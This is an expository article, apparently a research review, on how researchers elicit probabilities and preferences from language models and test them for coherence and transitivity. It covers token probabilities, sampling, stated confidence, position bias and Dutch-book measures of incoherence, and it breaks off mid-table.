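# Eliciting coherent probabilities and transitive preferences from language models

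## Model outputs, probabilities and preferences

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models with further training, and people ask them for probabilities, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, and for choices, such as which flight to take. Researchers study whether the probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, and whether the preferences are transitive, meaning that the choices fit a ranking. An elicitation is the procedure that produces these answers. It includes the prompt, the answer format, the number of times the researcher asks and the rule for reading the result, and changing any of these can change the answer.

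The fit matters because people act on the answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that people increasingly use language models to support life decisions, many of which depend on a forecast of a major life event, a natural disaster or an economic outcome. Models also choose on people's behalf. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the word "agent" for a language model that acts by calling other programs, for instance to order supplies. If someone gets 70% for rain in one chat and 50% for a dry day in another, the two numbers can't both be right. If an agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, it has no best supplier to order from.

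### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are single tokens, but Jurafsky and Martin split one 12-word German title into 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

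Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

To write text, the program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), the same prompt always yields the same text. More often it samples, drawing the token at random according to the distribution, so "all" comes up in about 44 runs out of 100. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities, because the program divides every logit by it before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to .59, and 0.1 raises it to .95. At a temperature of 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities,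 between .23 and .27.

A count of answers therefore means little without the temperature. The same model with the same scores can answer "all" in 44 samples out of 100 at one temperature and in 95 out of 100 at another. Researchers can't always control the temperature. Andrews and Sarkar set it to 1 where they could, but the services they used for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models did not let them set it.

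### The probability of a string and the probability of a claim

The probability of a continuation is the product of its next-token probabilities. In the textbook's example, "all" has probability .44 and "the" follows it with probability .77, so the continuation "all the" has probability .44 × .77, or about .34. Every finite string gets a probability in this way. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) formally defines a language model as a distribution that weights strings by how probable they are to occur in a language.

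There are several reasons not to read a probability of .9 on "yes" as 90% confidence that the answer is yes.

Different wordings of the same claim compete for probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC", which name the same thing, though probability that goes to one is lost to the other. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, describes a clinical case in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. The two phrases get .45 and .15 under one prompt, and .20 and .40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The top phrase changes, but the total probability for "this patient is urgent" is .60 both times.

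String probability also depends on factors unrelated to truth, such as length and word frequency. Each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1, so a wordy statement of a fact tends to be less probable than a short one, and rare words lower the probability further. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that linguists who use string probabilities to study grammar control for both by comparing pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical point.

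Text is a poor record of the world, and this is the hardest problem to get around. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates it with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates its training text will output "heads" as often as people write "heads" in such a context, which depends on writing habits as well as the coin. A model trained to answer correctly should instead put all its probability on heads, because always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, whereas guessing heads on a random 60% of tosses is right only 52% of the time (.6 × .6 + .4 × .4). Neither distribution is the .6 that a user asking about the coin wants to know. The probabilities of synonyms can be added up, at least in simple cases, but this does not convert a model's best guess into the chance of heads.

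*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes next-token probabilities from what philosophers call credences, which are degrees of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. A next-token probability measures how likely a token, which is usually less than a claim, is to appear next in a text. Deriving a credence from next-token probabilities requires a further rule, and much of the work of elicitation is choosing that rule.

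### Coherent probabilities

The numbers someone assigns to claims should obey the axioms of probability, which are easiest to see with a finite list of possibilities. For example, tomorrow will be either rainy or dry and either windy or calm, which makes four possible states of the weather. An event is any set of these states, so "rain" is the set of the two rainy ones.

- No event has a probability below 0.
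- The event that contains every state has probability 1.
- If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

The rest follows. Rain and no rain must add up to 1, and "rain and wind" can never be more probable than "rain". Here is one distribution that obeys the axioms:

| | Wind | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | .4 | .3 |
| Dry | .2 | .1 |

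A set of probabilities is coherent if some single distribution yields all of them. A forecaster who gives .7 for rain, .6 for wind and .4 for both is coherent, because all three follow from a distribution with .4 for both, .3 for rain only, .2 for wind only and .1 for neither. If the forecaster gave .2 for both instead, rain without wind would have to be .5 and wind without rain .4. Together with the .2, these add up to 1.1, which leaves −.1 for a dry, calm day, so no distribution yields all three answers. Each answer looks sensible by itself, so the fault is much easier to miss than in the stock example that Hofweber and colleagues use, a 90% probability of rain alongside a 60% probability of no rain.

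Coherence is a property of a set of answers. A single number between 0 and 1 for the probability of rain tomorrow can't be incoherent, and Andrews and Sarkar note that adding questions can never lower their measure of incoherence. Differently worded questions about the same event should get the same answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats this as a precondition of coherence, because the numbers have to attach to events rather than to descriptions of them. A prompt can also put a model into different roles, and it is unclear why answers given in different roles should agree. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, therefore suggests fixing one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions.

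### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherent forecasts need not be accurate or calibrated. A forecast is accurate if it is close to what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the events they give a probability of .8 happen. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by precisely 150%. The forecast is absurd but coherent, since a distribution with all its weight on one outcome is still a probability distribution.

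A forecaster can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose that in some town it rains on half of all days and half of all mornings are clear. The day stays dry 80% of the time after a clear morning and 20% of the time after a cloudy one. When asked for the probability of rain, a forecaster always gives the long-run average, .5. When asked for the probability of a dry day, the same forecaster checks the morning sky and gives .8 or .2. These answers are all calibrated, because it rains on half of the days given .5, and the days given .8 or .2 for dry turn out dry 80% or 20% of the time. Yet the two answers add up to 1.3 on every clear morning and .7 on every cloudy one, instead of 1. A language model could fail in the same way if two wordings of a question led it to use different parts of the same information.

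So a test of coherence can't replace a test against outcomes, but it has the large advantage of not needing them. Researchers can check coherence using only the answers and the logical relations between the events, whereas to check calibration they have to wait to see what the weather or the market does. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probabilities of a stock's return on single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, and could score the answers at once. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it allows no Dutch book, which is a set of bets at those probabilities that makes the person who holds them lose money whatever happens.

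### Preferences and utility

A preference compares two options. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a trip by train, plane or bus. Most experiments need only a minimal sense of preference, in which the assistant prefers the train to the plane if it picks the train when offered those two. This definition describes the assistant's answers and leaves open whether it wants anything. Probabilities need the same caution. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match its "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense.

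Preferences are complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent. A model that refuses to compare a flight with a bus trip leaves a gap in its preferences, which is different from indifference. If the model were indifferent, it should choose the flight once the fare drops by ten euros, but a refusal doesn't imply that it would.

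Preferences are transitive if, whenever x is preferred to y and y to z, x is also preferred to z. An assistant that picks the train over the flight and the flight over the bus should pick the train over the bus. If it picks the bus over the train, its preferences form a cycle, and none of the three options ranks highest. Cycles also expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it with the option it started with and less money.

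A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The transitive assistant's preferences fit 3 for the train, 2 for the flight and 1 for the bus. They also fit 50, 7 and −4, because so far only the order matters. No utility function fits the cycle, because the train's number would have to be higher than the flight's, the flight's higher than the bus's, and the bus's higher than the train's.

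For a finite list of options, a utility function can represent preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive. When they are, one such function assigns each option the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. If the train is preferred to the flight, then by transitivity the train is at least as good as everything that the flight is at least as good as. The train is also at least as good as itself, while the flight is not at least as good as the train, so the train's number is higher.

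Three options are enough to form a cycle, but they make a weak test of transitivity. They give three pairs, and picking one option from each pair gives eight possible patterns. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles, so an assistant that tossed a fair coin for each pair would appear transitive three times out of four.

Coherence and transitivity are thus the same type of requirement. Answers are coherent if and only if some probability distribution accounts for all of them, and transitive if and only if some utility function does. Andrews bases a programme for testing models without labelled data on this equivalence, but acknowledges that the distribution and the utility function that a model passes with "could be terrible".

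### Token probabilities, repeated samples and stated numbers

Researchers can get a probability or a preference from three kinds of model output: token probabilities, repeated samples and stated numbers. Token probabilities are the output of softmax, and only some providers release them. Repeated samples are the answers a model gives when it is run many times on the same prompt. Wagner and Abend note that counting these answers can often approximate the token probabilities of a closed model. Stated numbers are probabilities that the model writes in its text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to follow its answers with phrases such as "90% confidence", which they called verbalized probability. To measure a preference between a train and a flight, a researcher can compare the probabilities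 of the tokens "train" and "flight", count how often the model chooses the train in a hundred samples, or ask it to score each option out of ten.

A stated number is also a string, so it has a string probability. When someone asks about rain, a model might write "70%" with probability .9 and "60%" with probability .1. Here .9 is the probability that the model writes "70%", while 70% is the stated probability of rain. Dixon therefore treats a printed number and the probability of a phrase as separate measurements, and does not assume that they are equal or that either is the probability the user wants.

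## Reading a probability or a choice from the output

The simplest way to get a probability for a claim is to ask the model whether the claim is true and read the next-token probability of "yes". Suppose the question is "Is it the case that it will rain tomorrow?" and the possible replies have these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | .42 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "indeed" | .03 |
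| All ways of disagreeing, such as "no" or "never" | .25 |
| Anything else, such as a refusal | .30 |

Hofweber and colleagues start from the probability, for example .42, that a model gives to "yes" as the next token after "Is it the case that p?". Their Minimal Assent Connection links belief to agreement. A model minimally assents to the claim p if this probability is high enough. Reading the probability takes one run of the model and works for any claim that fits into the question. As a credence, the number is too low, because the model can also agree in other words and some replies neither agree nor disagree.

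### From "yes" to a credence

Adding up every way of agreeing deals with the other words:

assent(p) = the sum of P(reply | "Is it the case that p?") over all replies that agree

In the example this is .42 + .03 = .45. The sum includes replies of several tokens, such as "I couldn't agree more", so a researcher has to list them and multiply the token probabilities in each. Any such list is incomplete, so the total is still too low.

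Hofweber and colleagues then define dissent(p) in the same way, as the sum over all replies that disagree, and set

credence(p) = assent(p) / (assent(p) + dissent(p))

This gives .45 / (.45 + .25), or .64. The division normalises the weights of the admissible answers so that they sum to 1, here .64 for rain and .36 against. A simpler version, the Yes-No approximation, counts only the tokens "yes" and "no". If "no" has .23 of the .25 for dissent, the approximation gives .42 / (.42 + .23), or .65. Hofweber and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine how close the two results are in a given model.

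Normalising assumes that the .30 probability of other replies would split between assent and dissent in the same ratio as the rest. If all of those replies were really agreement, the credence would be .75, and if all were disagreement, .45. The ratio also doesn't show the total probability of assent and dissent. Assent of .0045 and dissent of .0025 also give .64, even though 99.3% of the probability is on other replies, so it helps to know the total before dividing.

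*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) estimates the probability a model assigns to an entity being real by reading the probabilities of certain tokens, which sometimes have little of the total probability. To check these estimates, the researchers also sampled whole replies at a high temperature and had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sort them into "real" and "not real". The two estimates had a correlation of .974 across 72 combinations of model family, training stage, method and type of entity. This suggests that the token method orders the results reliably, although the sampled replies showed sharper differences between real and unreal entities.

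Someone also has to decide which replies count as agreement. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies that comment on the model's own certainty, such as "I am quite sure that p". They argue that such a comment ought to match the credence, and nobody can check whether it does if the comment helped determine the credence. If a model hedges most of its answers, the ratio then depends on the few it doesn't hedge. Wagner and Abend raise the same difficulty for anyone who groups strings by meaning and adds up their probabilities, since it is unclear what "probably heads" should count towards. The formula also captures only what a model's answers reveal, and Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it would go wrong for a model that could lie.

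### Asking the opposite question

If we then ask the same model, in a new chat, "Is it the case that it will not rain tomorrow?", it might be equally likely to assent or dissent, which would make its credence in no rain .50. The probabilities for each prompt sum to 1, with .64 and .36 for the first and .50 and .50 for the second, but the credences in rain and in no rain sum to 1.14.

Normalisation can't prevent this, because it rescales the replies to each prompt separately. It doesn't connect dissent from "it will rain" with assent to "it will not rain", so making the two agree takes a separate correction. Some of the mismatch may even come from the rule used to read the replies. In reply to a negative question, "no" can mean "no, it won't rain", and a rule that counts every "no" as dissent would misread this agreement.

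Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, prove a related result about the probabilities of the sentences themselves. A distribution over strings divides a total probability of 1 among all strings. If any string other than "it will rain" and "it will not rain" has some probability, those two sum to less than the 1 that coherence requires. Asher and Bhar propose treating "not" as an operation rather than as another word, and setting the probability of the negated sentence to 1 minus that of the original.

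In the example, their rule would give .36 for no rain without asking the second question. This is a reasonable way to build a system that handles negation, but it can't test whether a system does so, because the second number is computed from the first and always agrees with it. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave the equation out of their definition of credence. In their view, a rational believer should assent to "not p" as strongly as it dissents from p, but one that doesn't still has credences.

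### Competition between wordings

Adding up the probabilities of all the ways of saying "yes" is manageable because there are few common ones. Open answers have many more synonyms, and a correct answer can lose to a wrong one merely because its probability is split among more of them. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, where the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model given only the question is likely to continue with "bathtub", which isn't an option but takes probability away from "whirlpool bath". They also report that GPT-3 correctly picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" when the other option reads "U.S. of A."

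Their correction compares each option's probability with how probable it would be without the question:

score(option) = P(option | question) / P(option | a short neutral lead-in)

The rule divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after the lead-in alone, which for one dataset was "? the answer is:". As a made-up example, suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability .002 after the question and .00001 after the lead-in, while "puddle" has .004 and .0001. Puddle is more probable after the question, but whirlpool bath scores 200 and puddle only 40. On the largest GPT-3 model, choosing the answer with the highest score raised accuracy on the science questions in OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on an easier set, ARC-Easy, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

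*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) corrected for a wider group of biases. Its prompts contained a few solved examples, such as film reviews labelled Positive or Negative, followed by a new review. Reordering the same four examples moved GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model tended to repeat labels that were frequent in the prompt or near its end. It also favoured common words, answering "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a dataset with equal numbers of items in 14 classes.

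Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the review with "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. To correct for this, they divided each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and chose the label with the larger result. If a review gets .60 for Positive and .40 for Negative, the results are .60 / .618 = .97 and .40 / .382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to Negative. They call this contextual calibration because it corrects for the bias, like zeroing a scale before weighing something. The resulting probabilities don't necessarily match frequencies.

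An empty input isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", the model leans towards answering yes, perhaps because the two strings are identical, and a correction based on that output then introduces its own bias.

Both corrections are designed to pick the right option, and neither is a reliable way to get a credence. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, note that the scores of Holtzman and colleagues can exceed 1, as the 200 above does. Rescaling them to sum to 1 wouldn't help much, because dividing by an answer's probability without the question removes the advantage of common words but also penalises an answer for being right for many questions. The 50% target has a similar fault outside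 balanced datasets. For example, a forecaster who knows only that a town is in a desert should give rain tomorrow a probability below .5.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when competition can matter. The synonyms' probability can't exceed what is left over from the listed options. If that remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, no reassignment of it can change the winner. With .55 for "whirlpool bath" and .35 for "puddle", .10 is left over, and adding all of it to "puddle" would give only .45. In the rain example, reassignment could change the winner, because assent leads dissent by .20 and .30 is unassigned.

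The easiest way to shrink the remainder is to print the options in the prompt. When the prompt also included two solved examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the answers of instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow instructions). For models that made good use of printed options, the correction of Holtzman and colleagues generally lowered accuracy. However, printing the options reduced accuracy for some models without instruction tuning, including OPT 30B and the GPT-3 model curie, even though more of the probability landed on the options. Most current assistants are instruction-tuned, so both corrections are now mainly of historical interest, but people still list the allowed answers in the prompt.

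### Counting repeated answers

Where token probabilities aren't available, a researcher can run the same prompt many times and count the replies of each kind. In the general form given in *Sample What You Say* (2026), a rule assigns every possible reply to an outcome, with one outcome reserved for invalid replies. The probability of an outcome is the total probability of the replies assigned to it, which the researcher estimates by the share of samples with that outcome. So 100 samples from the rain prompt should contain about 45 that agree, 25 that disagree and 30 others, and dropping the others gives roughly .64 again. The researcher doesn't have to list synonyms in advance, because the rule only has to sort the replies that occur.

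Open answers need careful sorting. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) first merges replies that differ only in capitals, punctuation or articles. Several variants of a language model then judge whether each pair of remaining answers means the same thing as a response to the question. Two answers go into one group only if every variant makes "yes" at least as probable as "no". The grouping therefore has the same weaknesses as any other method that uses yes-no readings, and requiring unanimity makes it more likely to split synonyms than to merge different answers.

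Counting also adds random error. If the true probability is P and the number of samples is n, the standard error of the observed share is

√(P × (1 − P) / n)

For P = .6 and 20 samples, the standard error is √(.24 / 20), or .11. About two standard errors either side gives a range of .39 to .81, which hardly narrows down the answer. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and a standard error of .02 takes 600. Unanimous answers can also mislead, because a model that disagrees 14% of the time will still agree 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Refusals increase the error further, since only about 70 of 100 replies to the rain prompt count toward the ratio.

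Sampling error alone can make coherent answers look incoherent. Suppose the true credences are .6 for rain and .4 for no rain, and a researcher estimates each from 20 usable samples. The sum of the two estimates has a standard error of .15, so a sum of 1.14 would be unremarkable. With exact token probabilities, the same sum is a real discrepancy between the answers to the two prompts.

### Stated numbers

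The remaining option is to ask for the probability directly. This takes only one reply and doesn't require a list of synonyms or access to token probabilities. Wagner and Abend favour this method because a stated number describes the probability of the event itself, rather than the probability of a particular description of it. They add that the method doesn't ensure that the stated numbers obey the rules of probability, so someone has to check this from outside.

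Stated probabilities typically cluster on a few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to label film reviews and state its confidence. The model used only eight different values across the dataset, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100% and is mostly a multiple of 5. A coherence test on such numbers can miss small disagreements, because the model may round two different probabilities to the same 95%. It can also exaggerate small disagreements, because the model may round two similar probabilities to different values.

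Merdjanovska and colleagues recover some of the detail from the probabilities of the digits. If the tens digit is 9 with probability .7 and 8 with probability .3, and the units digit is 5 with probability .8 and 0 with probability .2, the weighted average is 87 from the tens plus 4 from the units, or 91%. The method ignores the fact that the units digit depends on which tens digit came first. On the four datasets they used, it increased the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630. But it needs token probabilities, so it can't be used when those are unavailable, which is when stated numbers are most useful.

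### How the readings compare

Merdjanovska and colleagues also compared the methods on the same four datasets. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Ranking is the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so .5 is chance level. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Reading (Qwen3-32B) | Calibration error | Ranking | Cost |
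|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | .283 | .623 | 1.0× |
| Share of four samples | .296 | .573 | 4.0× |
| Stated number | .235 | .661 | 1.7× |
| Stated numbers for the top two guesses | .202 | .689 | 2.3× |
| Stated number, averaged over four samples | .238 | .678 | 6.8× |
| Stated number, weighted by digit probabilities | .234 | .670 | 1.7× |

Counting does badly here partly because a share of four samples can only be 0, .25, .5, .75 or 1. Stated numbers do better than the label's token probability on both measures, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that stated confidence is less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence.

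Kim and Kang (2026) offer a good explanation for such conflicts in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They asked five open models questions from four datasets, and each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then kept each answer and its stated probability fixed and computed the answer's token probability in different contexts. (For answers of several tokens, they took the geometric mean so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage.) The average was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

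The change also affected which answers looked most reliable. Token probabilities had a ranking score of .568 after the bare question and .757 after the original prompt, while stated numbers scored .702 throughout. Which method ranked answers better therefore depended on where the researcher read the token probability. The better method switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only switches that the error margins supported. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, and moving the word "Answer:" had little effect. A claim that one method is better therefore means little unless it comes with the exact prompt.

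Kim and Kang's results also suggest that stated probabilities are sensitive to wording. When they supplied an answer and asked only for its probability, the stated number depended on how a correct answer was written, and it barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

Sampled and stated distributions can differ much more than this. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model was asked 300 times to name a single travel destination and gave only two different answers. When asked once for a whole distribution, it listed about 35 destinations, and the top five had only around half of the total probability. Drawing 300 times from that stated distribution would give far more than two destinations, so the two methods can't be measuring the same thing.

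Telling a model which distribution to follow may not help. In an experiment from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the target was one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. The ratio between the top two token probabilities was about 665 to 1 without the instruction and about 2.5 million to 1 with it. This may be because training rewards the best single reply, as in Wagner and Abend's example of the biased coin.

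Other comparisons use surveys and behavioural experiments, where human answers provide the correct distribution. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) asked models to state distributions because earlier work had found these closer to human opinion than token probabilities or strings of simulated answers. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models also came closer to the human data when they stated a distribution than when they answered repeatedly as individuals. Models built specifically to predict behaviour tended to come closer when they answered repeatedly. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second with that method and last on stated distributions.

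A stated number is usually the more sensible measure for a question about the world, such as the chance of rain, because a high frequency of "yes" may only show that "yes" is the model's best guess. When the question is what the model will do, such as which supplier it will order from, the frequency is the quantity of interest, and a stated number is at best a forecast of it. It is still unclear how a model produces the number it states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts the view that the number is a readout of token probabilities with the view that it is a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

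### Hidden probabilities and models that reason

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of "yes" after one chain then reflects that chain, and the overall probability is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

P(yes) = the sum of P(chain) × P(yes | chain) over all chains

Suppose six out of ten chains of thought conclude that it will rain, and the final answer always follows the chain. The token probability of "yes" is then close to 1 after those six chains and close to 0 after the other four, so no single reading gives .6. The share of "yes" answers over many runs gives about .6, but each sample requires generating a full chain. One can also ask the model to state a probability, but the number can vary from run to run, which is a reason to average several.

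If the provider hides token probabilities, the sum over assenting replies and the normalised ratio can only be estimated from the frequencies of sampled replies, and digit weighting can't be used. Access differs between models and settings. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI among the providers that return no token probabilities, but Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, obtained the five most probable tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by turning its reasoning off. They had to exclude Anthropic's Claude because it returns no token probabilities.

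A list of the five most likely tokens is enough for "yes" and "no" if those two have nearly all the probability, but it is too short to add up every way of agreeing. Turning reasoning off to get the list is a bigger compromise, because models that reason first can reach different conclusions. The probabilities then apply to a configuration that people may not be using.

### Forced choices and position bias

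Preferences raise the same problems of wording and refusal, and the usual answer is a forced choice between labelled options. The prompt describes a train journey as option 1 and a flight as option 2, and asks for the number only. The labels are single tokens without synonyms, so competition between wordings almost disappears. The choice probability follows from the same normalisation as before:

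P(train over flight) = P("1") / (P("1") + P("2"))

Wasson and colleagues used this format to ask five models which of two morally bad acts was worse. The two labels had over 98% of the probability on average in every model, so the division changed little. But a forced choice requires even a model with no preference to choose one of the labels, and something irrelevant may determine which.

A model's choice often depends on the order of the options. For example, it might choose the train over the alternative with probability .8 when the train is option 1, and .4 when it is option 2. The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and average, which gives .6. If the first position adds .2 to an option's probability and the second subtracts .2, the average removes the effect exactly. Swapping the order also swaps the labels, so averaging cancels a bias toward the token "1" as well as a bias toward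 the first position, but it doesn't show which bias caused the difference.

Averaging over the two orders loses information, however. A model that always picks the first option gets an average of .5 for every pair, and so does a model that is indifferent and unaffected by order. The average can also misstate the strength of a preference when the bias isn't a fixed amount. A probability near 0 or 1 has little room to become more extreme, so a strong bias towards the first option may raise .9 only to .99 when the preferred option comes first, but lower it to .5 when that option comes second. The average is then .745 instead of .9.

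Wasson and colleagues measured how much order matters. They used examples of violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, at six levels of severity. Each of the five models compared all 21 pairs at each level in both orders, which gave 30 sets of comparisons. In 26 of the 30, reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or changed which comparisons prevented a ranking. In one set for xAI's Grok, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. Even GPT-5.2, the most stable model, gave the same results in both orders for only three of its six sets.

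Such large effects make the average risky as evidence of a ranking. A made-up example with three ways to travel shows why:

| Choice probability | One order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train over flight | .9 | .4 | .65 |
| Flight over bus | .9 | .4 | .65 |
| Bus over train | .6 | .1 | .35 |

In the first column, the preferences form a cycle: the train beats the flight, the flight beats the bus and the bus beats the train. The second column has the reverse cycle. The averages rank the train first, the flight second and the bus third, but the model doesn't follow that ranking in either order. Wasson and colleagues found something similar when they averaged over both orders and all six levels of severity. Four of the five models then had a clear ranking, but for three of these, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, it matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Their result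 doesn't isolate the effect of order because they averaged over severity at the same time, but it does give a strong reason to test each order separately before averaging.

Choices from repeated samples also have sampling error. If a model picks the train in 12 of 20 runs, the observed share is .6, but a model equally likely to pick either option would pick the train at least 12 times about a quarter of the time. An observed share of .6 is two standard errors above .5 only with about 100 samples. Seven options form 21 pairs, so testing every pair takes about 2,100 runs, divided between the two presentation orders.

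## Checking and repairing a set of probabilities

Suppose a model gives a probability of .7 for rain tomorrow and .5 for no rain. These sum to 1.2, so no probability distribution yields both. Betting can measure how serious the conflict is. Suppose each probability is the price, in euros, of a ticket that pays €1 if the event happens, and the model has to buy or sell at that price. Someone who sells it one ticket for rain and one for no rain collects €1.20 and pays out €1, because exactly one ticket wins. The seller makes 20 cents whether or not it rains, so this pair of bets is a Dutch book.

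### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved in 1931 that a set of prices allows a Dutch book if and only if it is incoherent. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, restates the theorem in terms of a bookmaker who sets a price for every event and must accept bets in either direction at that price. De Finetti conceded that the terms of a single bet might reflect a love or fear of risk rather than a belief. Such attitudes can have little effect on the bookmaker's prices, because the customer can take either side of each bet.

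Coherent prices don't allow a guaranteed profit because, under the distribution they come from, each ticket's average payout equals its price. Every combination of bets therefore has an average profit of zero, so its profit can't be positive in every case.

Conversely, breaking any of the axioms makes a Dutch book possible. If a ticket has a negative price, the customer is paid to take something that can't lose money. If a ticket on a certain event costs less than €1, the customer buys it and makes a sure profit. If A and B can't both happen and a ticket on "A or B" costs more than separate tickets on A and B combined, the customer buys the separate tickets and sells the one on "A or B". The payouts cancel, so the customer keeps the difference in price.

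This argument assumes that the bookmaker prices every event, whereas a model answers only the questions someone asks. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, cover incomplete lists with Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. It implies that either some distribution yields all the listed probabilities or some set of bets wins in every case. Take the earlier forecaster who gives .7 for rain, .6 for wind and .2 for both. Answers to these three questions are coherent exactly when they satisfy four inequalities:

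- P(both) ≥ 0
- P(both) ≤ P(rain)
- P(both) ≤ P(wind)
- P(rain) + P(wind) − P(both) ≤ 1

The forecaster's answers break only the last condition, since .7 + .6 − .2 = 1.1. In the matching Dutch book, the bookmaker sells the forecaster a rain ticket and a wind ticket and buys back a ticket that pays if both occur. These trades bring in €1.10. The bookmaker's net payout is €1 if there is rain, wind or both, and nothing on a dry, calm day, so the profit is at least 10 cents.

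### The largest guaranteed profit

Almost any model would fail a strict test of coherence because of small errors, so it is more useful to ask how incoherent the answers are. Andrews and Sarkar measure this by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee. They first divide the possible outcomes into atoms, which are the finest outcomes that the events can distinguish. They then build an incidence matrix M with a row for each event and a column for each atom, in which a 1 means that the event happens in that atom. For the weather example, the matrix is:

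| | Rain, wind | Rain, calm | Dry, wind | Dry, calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain and wind | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, with a negative stake for a bet against the event. The stake costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens, so if atom j occurs the total profit is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all events. The bettor chooses the stakes that make the worst case as good as possible:

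arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Without the cap on total stakes, doubling every bet would double the profit, so any incoherent set would yield unlimited profit. Finding the best stakes is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. For the weather example, the solution puts a third of the total stake on each ticket, and the arbitrage profit is .1/3, or .033. For probabilities of .7 for rain and .5 for no rain, the profit is .2/2, or .1.

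Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the method with one set of answers from their stock-return experiment. Let z be a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. A model gave these probabilities:

| Event | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
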